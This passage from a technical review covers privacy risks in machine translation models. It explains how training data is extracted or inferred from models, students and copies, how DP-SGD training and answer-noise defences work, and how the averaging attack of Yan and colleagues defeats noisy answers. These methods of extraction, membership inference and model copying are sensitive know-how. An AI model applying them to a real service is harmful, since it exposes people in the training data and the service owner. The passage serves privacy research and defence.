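A US social security number has nine digits, so $|R|$ is a billion and the highest possible exposure, for a canary ranked first, is about 30. A number that the model never trained on has an exposure of about 1 on average, since it usually ranks somewhere in the middle of the list. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

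After a single insertion, the canary was about 1,000 times more likely than chance, an exposure of about 10. An attacker who tried numbers from most to least likely according to the model would reach the right one after about a million guesses, compared with an average of 500 million without the model. After four insertions, the model had completely memorised the number.

Commercial models train on far more text, so one sentence makes up a much smaller part of it. Carlini and colleagues ran a similar test on Smart Compose, Google's e-mail completion model, which they trained on a billion word sequences. The model showed no sign of memorising a canary that occurred once. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, the same as a single insertion in the translation model. In both cases, the canary made up one in 100,000 of the training examples. The number of passes over the data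 also differed, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a secret's share of the data matters more than the number of times it occurs.

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the model's probabilities, which a customer of a translation service usually can't. The customer also has more trouble prompting the model for a secret. A language model may complete a secret from its opening words, but a translation model translates what the customer enters, and a customer who can already type a secret number learns nothing from its translation.

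### Full translations from part of a sentence

Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, devised a test for extractive memorisation in translation. They take a sentence pair from the training data, cut off the end of the source, and have the model translate the rest with greedy decoding. The pair counts as memorised if the model produces the full training translation word for word from no more than 75% of the source.

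One of their English–German examples is "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses". In the training data, the German translation is "Warum in Peru studieren?", which leaves out the Spanish courses. The model gives this same translation when given only the first four words, and also when the ending is changed to "Summer Courses" or "University Courses". If the sentence starts with "You study in Peru?" instead, the model translates normally and includes the courses.

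This example is clear evidence that the model memorised a faulty translation, but an attacker gains little from it, since "Warum in Peru studieren?" is the correct German for the four words. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) gives a Polish example that is closer to real extraction. Given only the Polish for "national team of Trinidad and Tobago", a model outputs "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". The researchers had cut off the part that contained the word for football.

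Raunak and Menezes applied the test to an English–German model trained on 48.2 million pairs. Of 100,000 pairs that occurred once in the training data, the model had memorised 174, or 0.17%. The rate was 0.32% for pairs that occurred twice and 0.72% for those that occurred five times, although the last figure is based on only seven memorised pairs. Repetition had a much larger effect in a Turkish–English model trained on about 182,000 pairs, where the rate rose from 0.28% for pairs that occurred once to 11.4% for pairs that occurred twice. The memorised examples were mostly of poor quality, with formulaic sources and loose translations, which is typical of text collected automatically from the web.

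Some of what their own model had memorised also appeared in the output of commercial services. In October 2022, Google translated "Madam President, Commissioner, ladies and doctors" into German as though it ended in "ladies and gentlemen". Bing translated "our team is happy to be educated" using the standard German phrase for being at a customer's disposal. The companies could have picked up these stock phrases from many public sources, so the outputs don't harm anyone's privacy. But they indicate that commercial models memorise training data, and that customers can sometimes trigger memorised output with ordinary requests.

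The test is limited as an attack because checking the result requires the training translation. Raunak and Menezes suggest that an attacker could instead translate both a whole sentence and its opening, and look for cases where the two translations are identical. They leave open how well this would work.

### Word-for-word extraction in hundreds of languages

The usual extraction test for language models gives the model the first part of a training document and checks whether it continues with the exact next words. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023), which describes a web dataset and several Google translation models trained on it, explains why this test suits translation poorly. An exact match strongly suggests memorisation when a text, such as a story, could continue in many ways, but a sentence has far fewer good translations, so a model may produce the one in its training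 data simply because it translates well. When the source and target are in the same language, a match is even weaker evidence of memorisation, because the attacker has already supplied the text.

Kudugunta and colleagues therefore counted only text beyond what the input contained. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of a training passage. When the output was in the same language as the input, it had to match the original for 100 tokens, 50 more than the model had received. When the languages differed, they used the relative lengths of the two texts to estimate how much of the translation the input covered. If the translation was 1.5 times as long as the source, the first 50 source tokens corresponded to about 75 tokens of translation, so the output had to match for 125.

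| Task | Languages tested | Languages with some extraction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying text in the same language | 370 | 113 | 31% |
| Translating into another language | 146 | 16 | 11% |

Kudugunta and colleagues tested 2,000 passages per language. A memorisation rate of up to about 0.15% is compatible with finding nothing in 2,000 attempts, so the model may have memorised text even in languages without a hit. The test was also harder for translation than for copying. In copying, the model could read the first half of the required text from its input, while in translation it had to match the training translation word for word from the beginning, and one synonym was enough to fail. When they accepted matches that were 90% similar, they found more memorisation.

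The difference between the two tasks may also come from how the model was trained. Half of its training consisted of filling in missing passages in monolingual text, which is closer to reciting documents than translation is. Providers who add monolingual text to improve their models may therefore expose that text more than their translation data. Kudugunta and colleagues expected languages with little data to be the most vulnerable, but found no strong link between the amount of data and the extraction rate. They also planted almost two million canaries in the training data so that other researchers could study the released models.

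### What a student model inherits from its teacher

A copy is trained only on the service's translations, not on the data used to train the service. Some researchers have therefore proposed distillation as a privacy measure. A company trains a teacher model on private data, uses it to train a student model, and releases only the student. The student cannot contain more information about the private data than the teacher's answers did, but those answers may contain a lot of it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher can reproduce its training data, a student trained on its text may learn those passages too.

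For each of five language directions, Dankers and Raunak trained a large teacher model on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs and had it translate all the source sentences. They trained a smaller student model on these translations, and a baseline model of the same size as the student on the original human translations. They counted how often each model exactly reproduced an original training translation.

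The students reproduced the original translations 3.4% more often than the baselines did. This is a relative figure, and the absolute difference is small. In English to German, for example, the student reproduced 11.12% of the original translations and the baseline 10.65%. The students also scored higher than the baselines on ordinary quality tests, so better translation could explain some or all of the difference.

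Extractive memorisation differed much more. The table gives the share of exactly reproduced translations that each model could produce from at most 75% of the source.

| Direction | Teacher | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.88% | 0.63% | 0.36% |
| German to English | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.32% |
| Polish to English | 3.74% | 1.43% | 0.84% |
| English to Polish | 4.74% | 3.35% | 2.39% |
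| French to German | 0.55% | 0.41% | 0.26% |

On average, the students' rate was 57% higher than the baselines'. In English to German, the student memorised about 22,000 pairs in this way and the baseline about 12,000. Yet the teachers had reproduced on average only 18.4% of the original translations for the students to train on, while the baselines had trained on all of them.

The result depends on the teacher's decoding method. Dankers and Raunak used greedy decoding for the main experiment. When the teacher used beam search instead, students translating between English and German memorised slightly less than the baseline, while French–German students still memorised more. The students also inherited little from examples where the teacher had low confidence. Unusual pairs, which a model can translate as in the training data only if it has trained on them, were not especially common among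 those the students reproduced. This is reassuring, because a rare personal detail is more likely to be in an unusual sentence than in a stock phrase.

### Why language-model students memorised less

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text, then trained a student distilled from it and a directly trained baseline, each with 1.4 billion parameters. When given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, the teacher produced the next 50 exactly for 0.33% of passages, the baseline for 0.17% and the student for 0.07%. *From Teacher to Student* (2025), which used the older GPT-2 family, also reports less memorisation in distilled students than in directly trained models.

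Borkar and colleagues trained their main student on the teacher's full probabilities, which an outside copier doesn't have. But this does not explain the disagreement, because another student, trained only on text that the teacher had generated, also had a memorisation rate of 0.07%. The kind of training did affect which passages the students memorised. The student trained only on text, as a copier's would be, reproduced 50 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. That was 2.7 times as many as the student trained on probabilities, which reproduced 18, though both numbers are very small.

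A more likely reason for the disagreement is how much of the original text reached the students. A language model can continue the start of a web page in many ways, and this teacher reproduced the next 50 tokens for only about one passage in 300, so its students trained mostly on new text. A translation teacher has far fewer sensible options and reproduced 18.4% of the original translations, so its students trained on much more of the original data. The teacher's consistent wording may also have made those translations easier to memorise than they were among the varied human translations in the baseline's data.

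The two projects also measured different things. A model is unlikely to produce fifty specific tokens of web text by chance, but it could produce a short, predictable translation that way, even when the end of the source is missing. The language-model students also had extensive earlier training, while the translation models started from scratch. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the explanation remains a guess. The translation experiment is more relevant to someone copying a translation service, but it differs from a real copying attack in an important way.

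### An outside copier's position

Dankers and Raunak trained their student models on the teacher's own source sentences, which an outside copier doesn't have. Wallace and colleagues, for example, copied Google's system using sentences it had apparently never trained on. A service is less likely to output a translation from its training data when nobody has entered the matching source sentence, so a real copy should inherit less memorization than the 57% figure suggests. The copier may still submit some of the service's training sentences by accident if both collected text from the same websites, but that text is already public.

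A student model can reveal information about its teacher's training data even when the two were trained on no common sentences. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) trained teachers and students on separate data, including images and tabular records, and ran membership tests on the students. On average, these tests were less accurate than tests run on the teachers, but for many individual examples they worked almost as well. In one case, a student's predictions on ten other pictures were enough to tell with 73% accuracy whether its teacher had trained on a picture of a red parrot. Only two of the ten showed birds, but several of the others had similar red tones, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to classify them as birds.

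Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker could run membership tests on a copy without sending the suspected sentence to the service. However, their student models received full probabilities, and their attack required many shadow models trained on similar data.

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tested attacks on student models, including some trained only on a teacher's text. They trained the teacher on half of a collection of 11,000 instructions and answers, and the students on the other half. Attacks on students from one model family detected about 8% of the private examples on average at a false-alarm rate of 5%, where guessing would detect 5%. Most of the same attacks detected more than half when used on the teacher itself. Within that family, students trained on the teacher's text were about a third easier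 to attack at this false-alarm rate than students trained by other methods. Zhang and colleagues think the teacher repeated private sentences in its answers. A service trained on millions of sentence pairs would probably pass on less, because this teacher had memorised its few thousand examples very heavily.

A weak result may also mean that the test used the wrong text. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied a method in which the student generates text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for it. Tests on fixed reference answers found little evidence of which records the teacher had been trained on, while tests on new text generated by the student found more.

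For most attackers, the service is the better source of training data, because a copy can contain only what the service's translations revealed. But the owner of a copy can query it without limit, read its probabilities, and do both without the service's operator noticing. Jagielski and colleagues found that their attacks worked better on a trained student model than on the teacher's answers used to train it, apparently because training had combined many weak signals into one that was easier to detect. They did not test this on translation.

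## The case for training the translation model with differential privacy

Training data can leak from a translation service, or from a copy of it, because of what the model learned in training. Igamberdiev and colleagues, a group in Germany that includes Ivan Habernal and Doan Nam Long Vu, therefore train translation models with DP-SGD, which limits how much a model can learn from any one record. The guarantee holds against every attack on the training data, including attacks through a copy. So far, however, models trained this way have usually translated much worse, and the guarantee usually covers single sentences, even when the private information is spread across a whole conversation.

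### Why the noise belongs in training

The group first considers translation providers, which may reuse their users' text to develop their systems. A company or public authority may also train a model on its own private documents and then open the model to the public. The experiments imitate this second case. In both cases the organisation already holds the text, and the danger is that strangers could obtain it through the model.

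Because of the post-processing property, the privacy guarantee from noise added in training also applies to every answer the model later gives. Removing names from the data would be easier, but *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which simple anonymisation gave too little protection.

With private training, the provider still sees all the training text. Vu and colleagues describe their guarantee as central, meaning that people have to trust the provider to hold their text and run the algorithm correctly.

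### How DP-SGD works

Developers normally train a translation model by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the software takes a batch of sentence pairs and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. An unusual sentence can have a very large gradient, so a single step may leave a clear trace of it in the model.

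DP-SGD limits the size of that trace and then covers it with noise. With $N$ records, an intended batch size of $L$, a clipping limit $C$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a step size $\eta$, each step runs as follows:

1. Put each record in the batch with probability $q = L/N$, independently of the others. This is Poisson sampling.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a length of at most $C$: $\;\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)$.
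4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise, and divide by the batch size: $\;\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$.
5. Update the parameters: $\;\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \tilde g$.
6. Record the privacy this step has used, and stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the clipping limit is 1, and the batch contains three records.

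| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| C | (−6, 8) | 10 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The original gradients add up to (−2.7, 12.4), and record C accounts for most of that. The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 2.0), and removing any one record now moves the sum by a distance of at most 1. With $\sigma = 1$, the software adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number. If the draws are 0.5 and −0.7, the noisy sum is (0.8, 1.3) and the average is (0.27, 0.43). Someone who saw that result could not tell with any confidence whether record C was in the batch.

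Clipping also changed the sign of the first number in the example, so the model would move that parameter the wrong way even if the software added no noise. Developers accept this because they have no practical way to find out how much one record could influence training. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), computing that influence exactly is intractable in general, so DP-SGD imposes a limit instead.

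The noise stays the same size however many records are in the batch, so private training needs very large batches. Google's *VaultGemma* run used about 518,000 sequences per step with a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.61. A clipped gradient has a total length of at most $C$, but noise is added to every parameter separately, so its total length is about $\sigma C \sqrt{d}$ for $d$ parameters. For a billion parameters, this is about 19,400 times $C$. Even if all 518,000 gradients pointed in exactly the same direction, their sum would be only about 27 times as long as the noise. Real gradients mostly point in different directions, so the actual ratio is smaller.

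Sampling batches at random reduces the privacy loss counted for each step. A record that is absent from a batch loses no privacy in that step, so if the loss is ε for the batch, it is roughly $q\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset, where $q$ is the probability that a record is sampled. *VaultGemma*'s training data had 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch and took part in about four of the 100,000 steps on average.

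The total ε holds even against an attacker who sees the model after every training step, so a provider can release intermediate versions as well as the final one. But it does not always cover every training run. Vu and colleagues state that their ε covers a single run and excludes the trial runs they used to choose settings such as the step size.

### What private training cost in BLEU

Igamberdiev and colleagues started from mT5-small, a multilingual model already trained on public web text, and fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on three datasets. WMT-16 is a standard German–English dataset of 4.55 million sentence pairs. The other two stand in for private text. BSD has about 22,000 lines of fictional business conversation in Japanese and English, and ClinSPEn-CC has 1,065 sentence pairs from Spanish and English reports on Covid-19 patients. The unit of privacy was the sentence pair, and $\delta$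 was $10^{-8}$.

They also compared two ways of forming batches, shuffling and Poisson sampling. Many programs shuffle the data and work through it in order because this is simpler. The known privacy guarantee for shuffling is weaker, so ε values calculated for Poisson sampling overstate the protection of a shuffled run.

| Dataset and method | No privacy | ε = 1,000 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
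| WMT-16, Poisson sampling | 36.2 | 15.1 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| WMT-16, shuffling | 36.2 | 20.9 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| BSD, Poisson sampling | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ClinSPEn-CC, Poisson sampling | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With a properly calculated guarantee of ε = 5, the German–English model lost four fifths of its score, falling to a BLEU of 7, which means that its output is close to useless. The shuffled runs scored far higher, but the run that reached 19.8 does not support its stated guarantee of ε = 1.

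The column for ε = 1,000 is the most surprising, because the score still fell by more than half even though the noise is light and the privacy guarantee is worthless. The batch size probably explains part of this. The best batch for WMT-16 had 1,048,576 sentence pairs, almost a quarter of the dataset, and training lasted for at most 25 passes over the data. That allows about 125 model updates at most, which is very little training. Igamberdiev and colleagues think a wider search for good settings might raise the scores for Poisson sampling, so these figures are better treated as early results than as a measure of how much differential privacy must reduce translation quality.

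The clinical results are weak evidence either way, because the model scored only 5.4 even without differential privacy. They do illustrate a difficulty for the whole approach, which is that private text tends to come in small collections, and DP-SGD works worst on those.

### Sentences or whole conversations

Vu and colleagues then studied the case where the record is a whole document. They trained mLongT5, a multilingual model built for long texts, on three datasets, each in two forms. One form split the text into sentences, and the other joined each conversation or speech session into a single document.

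| Dataset | Content | Training sentences | Training documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | customer support, German and English | 13,380 | 355 |
| BSD | fictional business talk, Japanese and English | 20,000 | 670 |
| Europarl | European Parliament, German and English | 1,454,229 | 143,706 |

MAIA contains real conversations, but the data's owner had removed the personal details. The researchers replaced them with invented names and companies, keeping each name the same throughout a conversation, so that the models had something private to memorise.

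Sentence-level training on MAIA worked surprisingly well, with a BLEU score of about 35 at ε = 10. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero scores on BSD in the earlier experiments, which had more training sentences. Possible reasons are that German is much closer to English than Japanese is, that customer support is full of stock phrases, and that the model was different. Every line also begins with a label such as "Customer:", which a model can easily get right, and this must raise the score a little.

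Sample translations show errors that BLEU can miss. In one, a customer writes in clumsy German about having bought a book directly from Geisler Conradi GmbH. The ordinary sentence-level model translates this roughly correctly, but the model at ε = 10 mistranslates it to mean that the customer bought the company. In a Europarl example, a speaker welcomes measures against money laundering. The model at ε = 313 changes "money laundering" to "fraud", and the model at ε = 10 omits the purpose of the measures.

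With document-level training, the model could not produce a usable sentence on Europarl even at ε = 3,130. In one example, it repeated the speaker's name until it reached the output length limit. On BSD, at ε = 400, it translated a question about cup designs as a string of identical dates.

The number of records explains much of this. Vu and colleagues trained on MAIA's 355 conversations in batches of 256, so each conversation had a 72% chance of being in any given step. When they trained on 13,380 sentences in batches of 1,024, the chance was 8%. The more likely a record is to be in each step, the more noise is needed for the same ε, so training on conversations required much more noise. Long texts are also harder to learn from, even without added noise.

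The researchers got better results by training the model further on public data before the private phase. This training used about 850,000 documents from WMT22, a public translation collection, and did not use DP-SGD. After private training, the models produced recognisable translations even at ε = 1, although they tended to repeat a sentence several times when given only one to translate. Vu and colleagues say that cutting off the repeats brings the output close to the sentence-level model's.

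But most of the model's performance came from the public data. On BSD at ε = 1, it scored about 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. It had scored the same before training on any private conversations, so it had learned nothing measurable from them.

### When a name recurs

A sentence-level guarantee hides the removal of one line, but not the removal of a name that appears in several lines. Clipping limits each line's contribution to a model update to $C$. Ten lines that change the model in the same direction can together contribute up to $10C$, while the noise is scaled to hide a contribution of only $C$.

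In announcing *VaultGemma*, Google said that a model trained with differential privacy essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain information about it. Google added that when the data can be sorted by user, it would be better to protect everything from one user.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested this on VaultGemma itself in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. Google had checked roughly a million training samples and detected no memorisation. Diwan and colleagues chose 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection, and gave the model the first half of each. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with a similar training recipe. They could not check how often these passages occur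 in VaultGemma's own training data, which Google has not released. The result is still what one would expect from the guarantee, since repeating a passage five times raises its ε from 2 to 10.

Converting the guarantee to cover a group of $k$ lines multiplies ε by $k$, and *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023) gives the formula for the new δ:

$$\delta' = \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

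Vu and colleagues set $\delta$ at $10^{-8}$. At ε = 10, $\delta'$ is about 0.0002 for a group of two lines but above 1 for three, which makes the guarantee meaningless. At ε = 1, $\delta'$ stays below 1 for groups of up to 18 lines, but the average conversation in MAIA has 38.

A related conversion method avoids the problem with $\delta$ but makes ε much larger instead. For a typical DP-SGD set-up, *ULDP-FL* (2023) reports that ε rises from 2.85 for one record to 2,100 for a group of 32 and 11,400 for a group of 64.

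Part of this is an artefact of general-purpose rules. In *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, Ganesh (2024) calculates the guarantee for a group directly from the way DP-SGD samples records and adds noise. In one of his examples, standard software gave an infinite ε for any group of nine or more records, while his method gave an ε close to nine times that for one record.

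Even better accounting does not give long conversations a useful guarantee. Ganesh treats $k$ times the single-record ε as the minimum for $k$ records, so at ε = 10 per line, an average MAIA conversation has an ε of at least 380, and the longest, with 99 lines, at least 990. Conversion remains useful for a name that occurs in two or three lines if ε per line is about 1. On MAIA, the sentence-level model lost its quality advantage over the document-level ones at about that ε.

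### What the leakage test measured

To estimate the share of personal details each model exposed, Vu and colleagues ran a simple membership attack. They computed the model's loss on each sentence pair, which is low when the model gives the reference translation a high probability, and classified the pair as training data if the loss was below a threshold. They then used software to count the names, web addresses and similar details in the training sentences that the attack had correctly identified, and divided that count by the number of such details in all the training sentences they tested.

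| Training on MAIA | No privacy | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | about 0.80 | about 0.40 |
| Documents | below 0.25 | 0 |

Someone who tossed a coin to decide which sentences to label as training data would score about 0.5, which is why Vu and colleagues use 50% as their benchmark for a private model. The fall from 0.80 to 0.40 therefore does not mean that an attacker could still extract 40% of the names.

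The zero for documents also comes partly from the model's failure to learn. The threshold was the average loss of the ordinary sentence-level model on its training data. A model that translates badly has a high loss on nearly everything, so the attack labels almost nothing as training data and finds no personal details. The BSD results support this explanation. Without DP-SGD, the document-level model with extra public training exposed about 0.75 of the details there, slightly more than the sentence-level model, so joining lines into documents does not by itself prevent memorisation.

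The attack also assumes that the attacker has much more access and information than a customer of a translation service would. The attacker needs the model's probabilities to compute its loss, and must already have both the source sentence and its translation. The attack reveals only whether that pair was in the training data.

In another respect the attack is too weak, because it judges each sentence separately and ignores the recurrence of a name across a conversation. Sentence-level privacy is vulnerable to exactly this kind of recurrence. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that only an attack that used these connections between sentences could show the advantage of protecting whole documents. For now, the case for document-level privacy rests mainly on the definition of the guarantee, since the measurements add little.

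### A copy has the same guarantee

Suppose that $\mathcal{A}$ is a private training algorithm and that $f$ stands for everything a copier does: choosing sentences, collecting the translations and training a new model on them. For neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible copies,

$$P[f(\mathcal{A}(D)) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[f(\mathcal{A}(D')) \in S] + \delta$$

The result follows directly from the definition of differential privacy, whose inequality holds for every set of possible outputs of $\mathcal{A}$, including the set of models that would lead the copier to a copy in $S$. If the copier makes random choices, the inequality holds for each outcome of those choices and so also on average.

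Copying a service trained with differential privacy therefore harms its owner but adds no privacy loss for the people in the training data. The same is true of stealing the model file. The privacy guarantee limits attacks on the copy as much as attacks on the original, and the owner could publish the model without weakening that guarantee for anyone.

The gaps in the guarantee also carry over to the copy. If the unit of privacy was a sentence, a name that recurs in thirty lines is as exposed in the copy as in the service. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that post-processing covers only computation that is independent of the private data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover what a copy learns from other sources, such as a leaked file of the same conversations.

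The largest gap is that ε covers only the fine-tuning data. In both sets of translation experiments, the researchers began with a model that others had trained on web text without differential privacy. The *VaultGemma* report warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may have memorised personal details before private training began. Google therefore trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the first step.

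### How far the quality gap has closed

Vu and colleagues' scores from 2024 appear to be the latest published for translation models trained with DP-SGD. Some newer work, such as *Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage* (2026), instead addresses the privacy of text that users submit to a finished model. The best evidence on the quality gap since 2024 comes from language models.

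*VaultGemma* has a billion parameters, and Google trained it on 2,048 of its own AI chips. The table compares its test scores with those of an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Model | School science (ARC-E) | Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion, ε ≤ 2 | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
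| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now gives results comparable to those of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That is a real advance on models that could barely form a sentence, but the comparison is generous on HellaSwag, where VaultGemma scores almost nine points below GPT-2. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on trivia, which makes sense because a model can learn grammar from millions of sequences, while an obscure fact may occur in only a handful.

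Google's experiments also suggest that developers can narrow the gap by using a much smaller model and much larger batches than they would without private training. Increasing ε brings diminishing returns unless they also add computing power or data, so a provider with a small private dataset cannot recover the lost quality just by relaxing the guarantee.

Ramesh and colleagues measured how many more false statements a language model makes when it is trained with differential privacy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles from their titles. They used an automatic checker to find the share of claims that the real article supported. The test topics were AI products and scientific subjects whose articles were written after GPT-J's training data ended.

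| GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy by four to five points. At ε = 16, the private model kept about a fifth of that gain on AI topics and somewhat more than a third on science. At ε = 8, it did slightly worse on AI topics than the model that was not trained on the articles, though the difference may be due to chance. The private models often had better perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, so developers who check only perplexity could miss the loss in accuracy.

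The researchers link the errors to flatter predictions. Private training spread the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also tried distributing the noise more cleverly during training, but this did not help. Others are still looking for improvements. For example, *DP-SelFT* (2026) uses selective fine-tuning, and *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning.

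Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact occurred. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that occurred only once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts even at that rate. GPT-2 is small and the dataset was tiny, so the thresholds would be different for a commercial system.

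A translation model depends less on stored facts, because the source sentence supplies them, but it must learn to translate unusual terms. Clients often fine-tune a translation model to teach it their product names and technical vocabulary. If a term occurs in only a few documents, a strict document-level guarantee prevents the model from learning it, whether the term names a patient or a valve.

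General translation ability is much safer. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not significantly damage what GPT-J had already learned from public text. A provider can therefore build a good translator from public data, then fine-tune it with differential privacy at little risk to its existing quality. The experiments with customer conversations and Wikipedia articles suggest that the translator will also gain little from the private data at strict values of ε.

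## The case for adding privacy noise to the service's answers

Private training requires retraining the model and has so far greatly reduced translation quality. A provider that already has a good model could keep it unchanged and randomise its answers instead. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) surveyed more than 100 papers on model copying and found that the most common defences were altering the answers and monitoring the queries.

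Researchers have added noise to the answers for two different purposes. Boundary differential privacy hides details of the model from someone trying to copy it, but gives the people in the training data no privacy guarantee. Private prediction protects those people, but its privacy loss grows with every answer, and copying a translation service can take millions of answers.

### Blurring the answers near the boundary

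*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) aims to protect classifiers that answer yes or no, such as spam filters. Such a classifier divides all possible inputs into two regions, separated by its decision boundary. Anyone who knows where the boundary runs can reproduce the model. Efficient copiers therefore send inputs that differ very slightly and look for the point where the answer changes. Queries far from the boundary reveal much less.

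The defence randomises answers only for queries within a distance Δ of the boundary. To check the distance, the software moves the query by Δ in both directions along each of its $d$ input values and runs the model on all $2d$ results. If any result gets a different answer from the original query, the software randomises its response. Zheng and colleagues expect most customers' queries to be farther from the boundary and receive true answers.

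Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the true answers to two queries in the zone, and $A(y_1)$ and $A(y_2)$ the answers that the service returns. Boundary differential privacy requires

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P[\,y_1 = y_2 \mid A(y_1), A(y_2)\,]}{P[\,y_1 \ne y_2 \mid A(y_1), A(y_2)\,]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

With a small ε, someone who sees both answers can hardly tell whether the two queries lie on the same side of the boundary. To meet this condition, the service tosses a biased coin, much as in the survey on embarrassing subjects. It returns the true answer with probability $\tfrac12 + a$ and the false one with probability $\tfrac12 - a$, where

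$$a = \frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon} - 1}}{2 + 2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Suppose the true answers are the same. The returned answers agree if both are true or both are false, which has probability $(\tfrac12 + a)^2 + (\tfrac12 - a)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2a^2$. Since $4a^2$ works out to $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$, the ratio of agreeing to disagreeing is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 + 2a^2}{\tfrac12 - 2a^2} = \frac{1 + 4a^2}{1 - 4a^2} = e^{\varepsilon}$$

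At ε = 0.01, the main setting in the experiments, $a$ is about 0.035, so the service gives the false answer 46.5% of the time. Zheng and colleagues don't report this rate. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) gives it as 48%, which doesn't match the formula.

This ε is not comparable with the ε of private training. The proof assumes that every combination of true answers is equally likely beforehand, whereas ordinary differential privacy makes no assumption about what the attacker already believes. The noise also hides the answer to a query rather than a record in the training data. If the model has memorised something about a person and the relevant query lies far from the boundary, the service returns the memorised answer unchanged.

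### What the noise did to copies

Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on two public datasets. One describes mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and the other records whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a simple linear classifier and a small neural network on each. Their copier knew the model's design and sent up to 20,000 queries chosen to locate the boundary.

With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the rate at which copies agreed with the original near the boundary fell by up to 12%. The noise had little effect below 5,000 queries. In three of the four combinations of dataset and model, more than 80% of the service's answers were still true after 20,000 queries.

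Concentrating the noise near the boundary protected the model there 5% to 7% better than spreading it evenly. The researchers compared the defence with a service that flipped answers at random everywhere, at a rate that made copies of either service equally good overall.

The width of the zone mattered more than ε. Widening Δ from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced agreement by up to 12%, while lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01 reduced it by at most 4%. According to the formula, that change in ε raises the share of false answers in the zone from 22% to 46%. It probably had so little effect on the copies because training on many nearby answers cancels much of the noise.

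### Averaging the noise away

Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, turned this weakness into an attack. A linear model with $n$ inputs has $n + 1$ unknown coefficients, so $n + 1$ well-chosen queries are enough to determine them. The attacker sends each query several times, averages the answers to reduce the noise, and solves for the coefficients. If the averages are still too uncertain, the attacker doubles the number of repeats. For a neural network, the attacker uses the averaged answers to train a copy.

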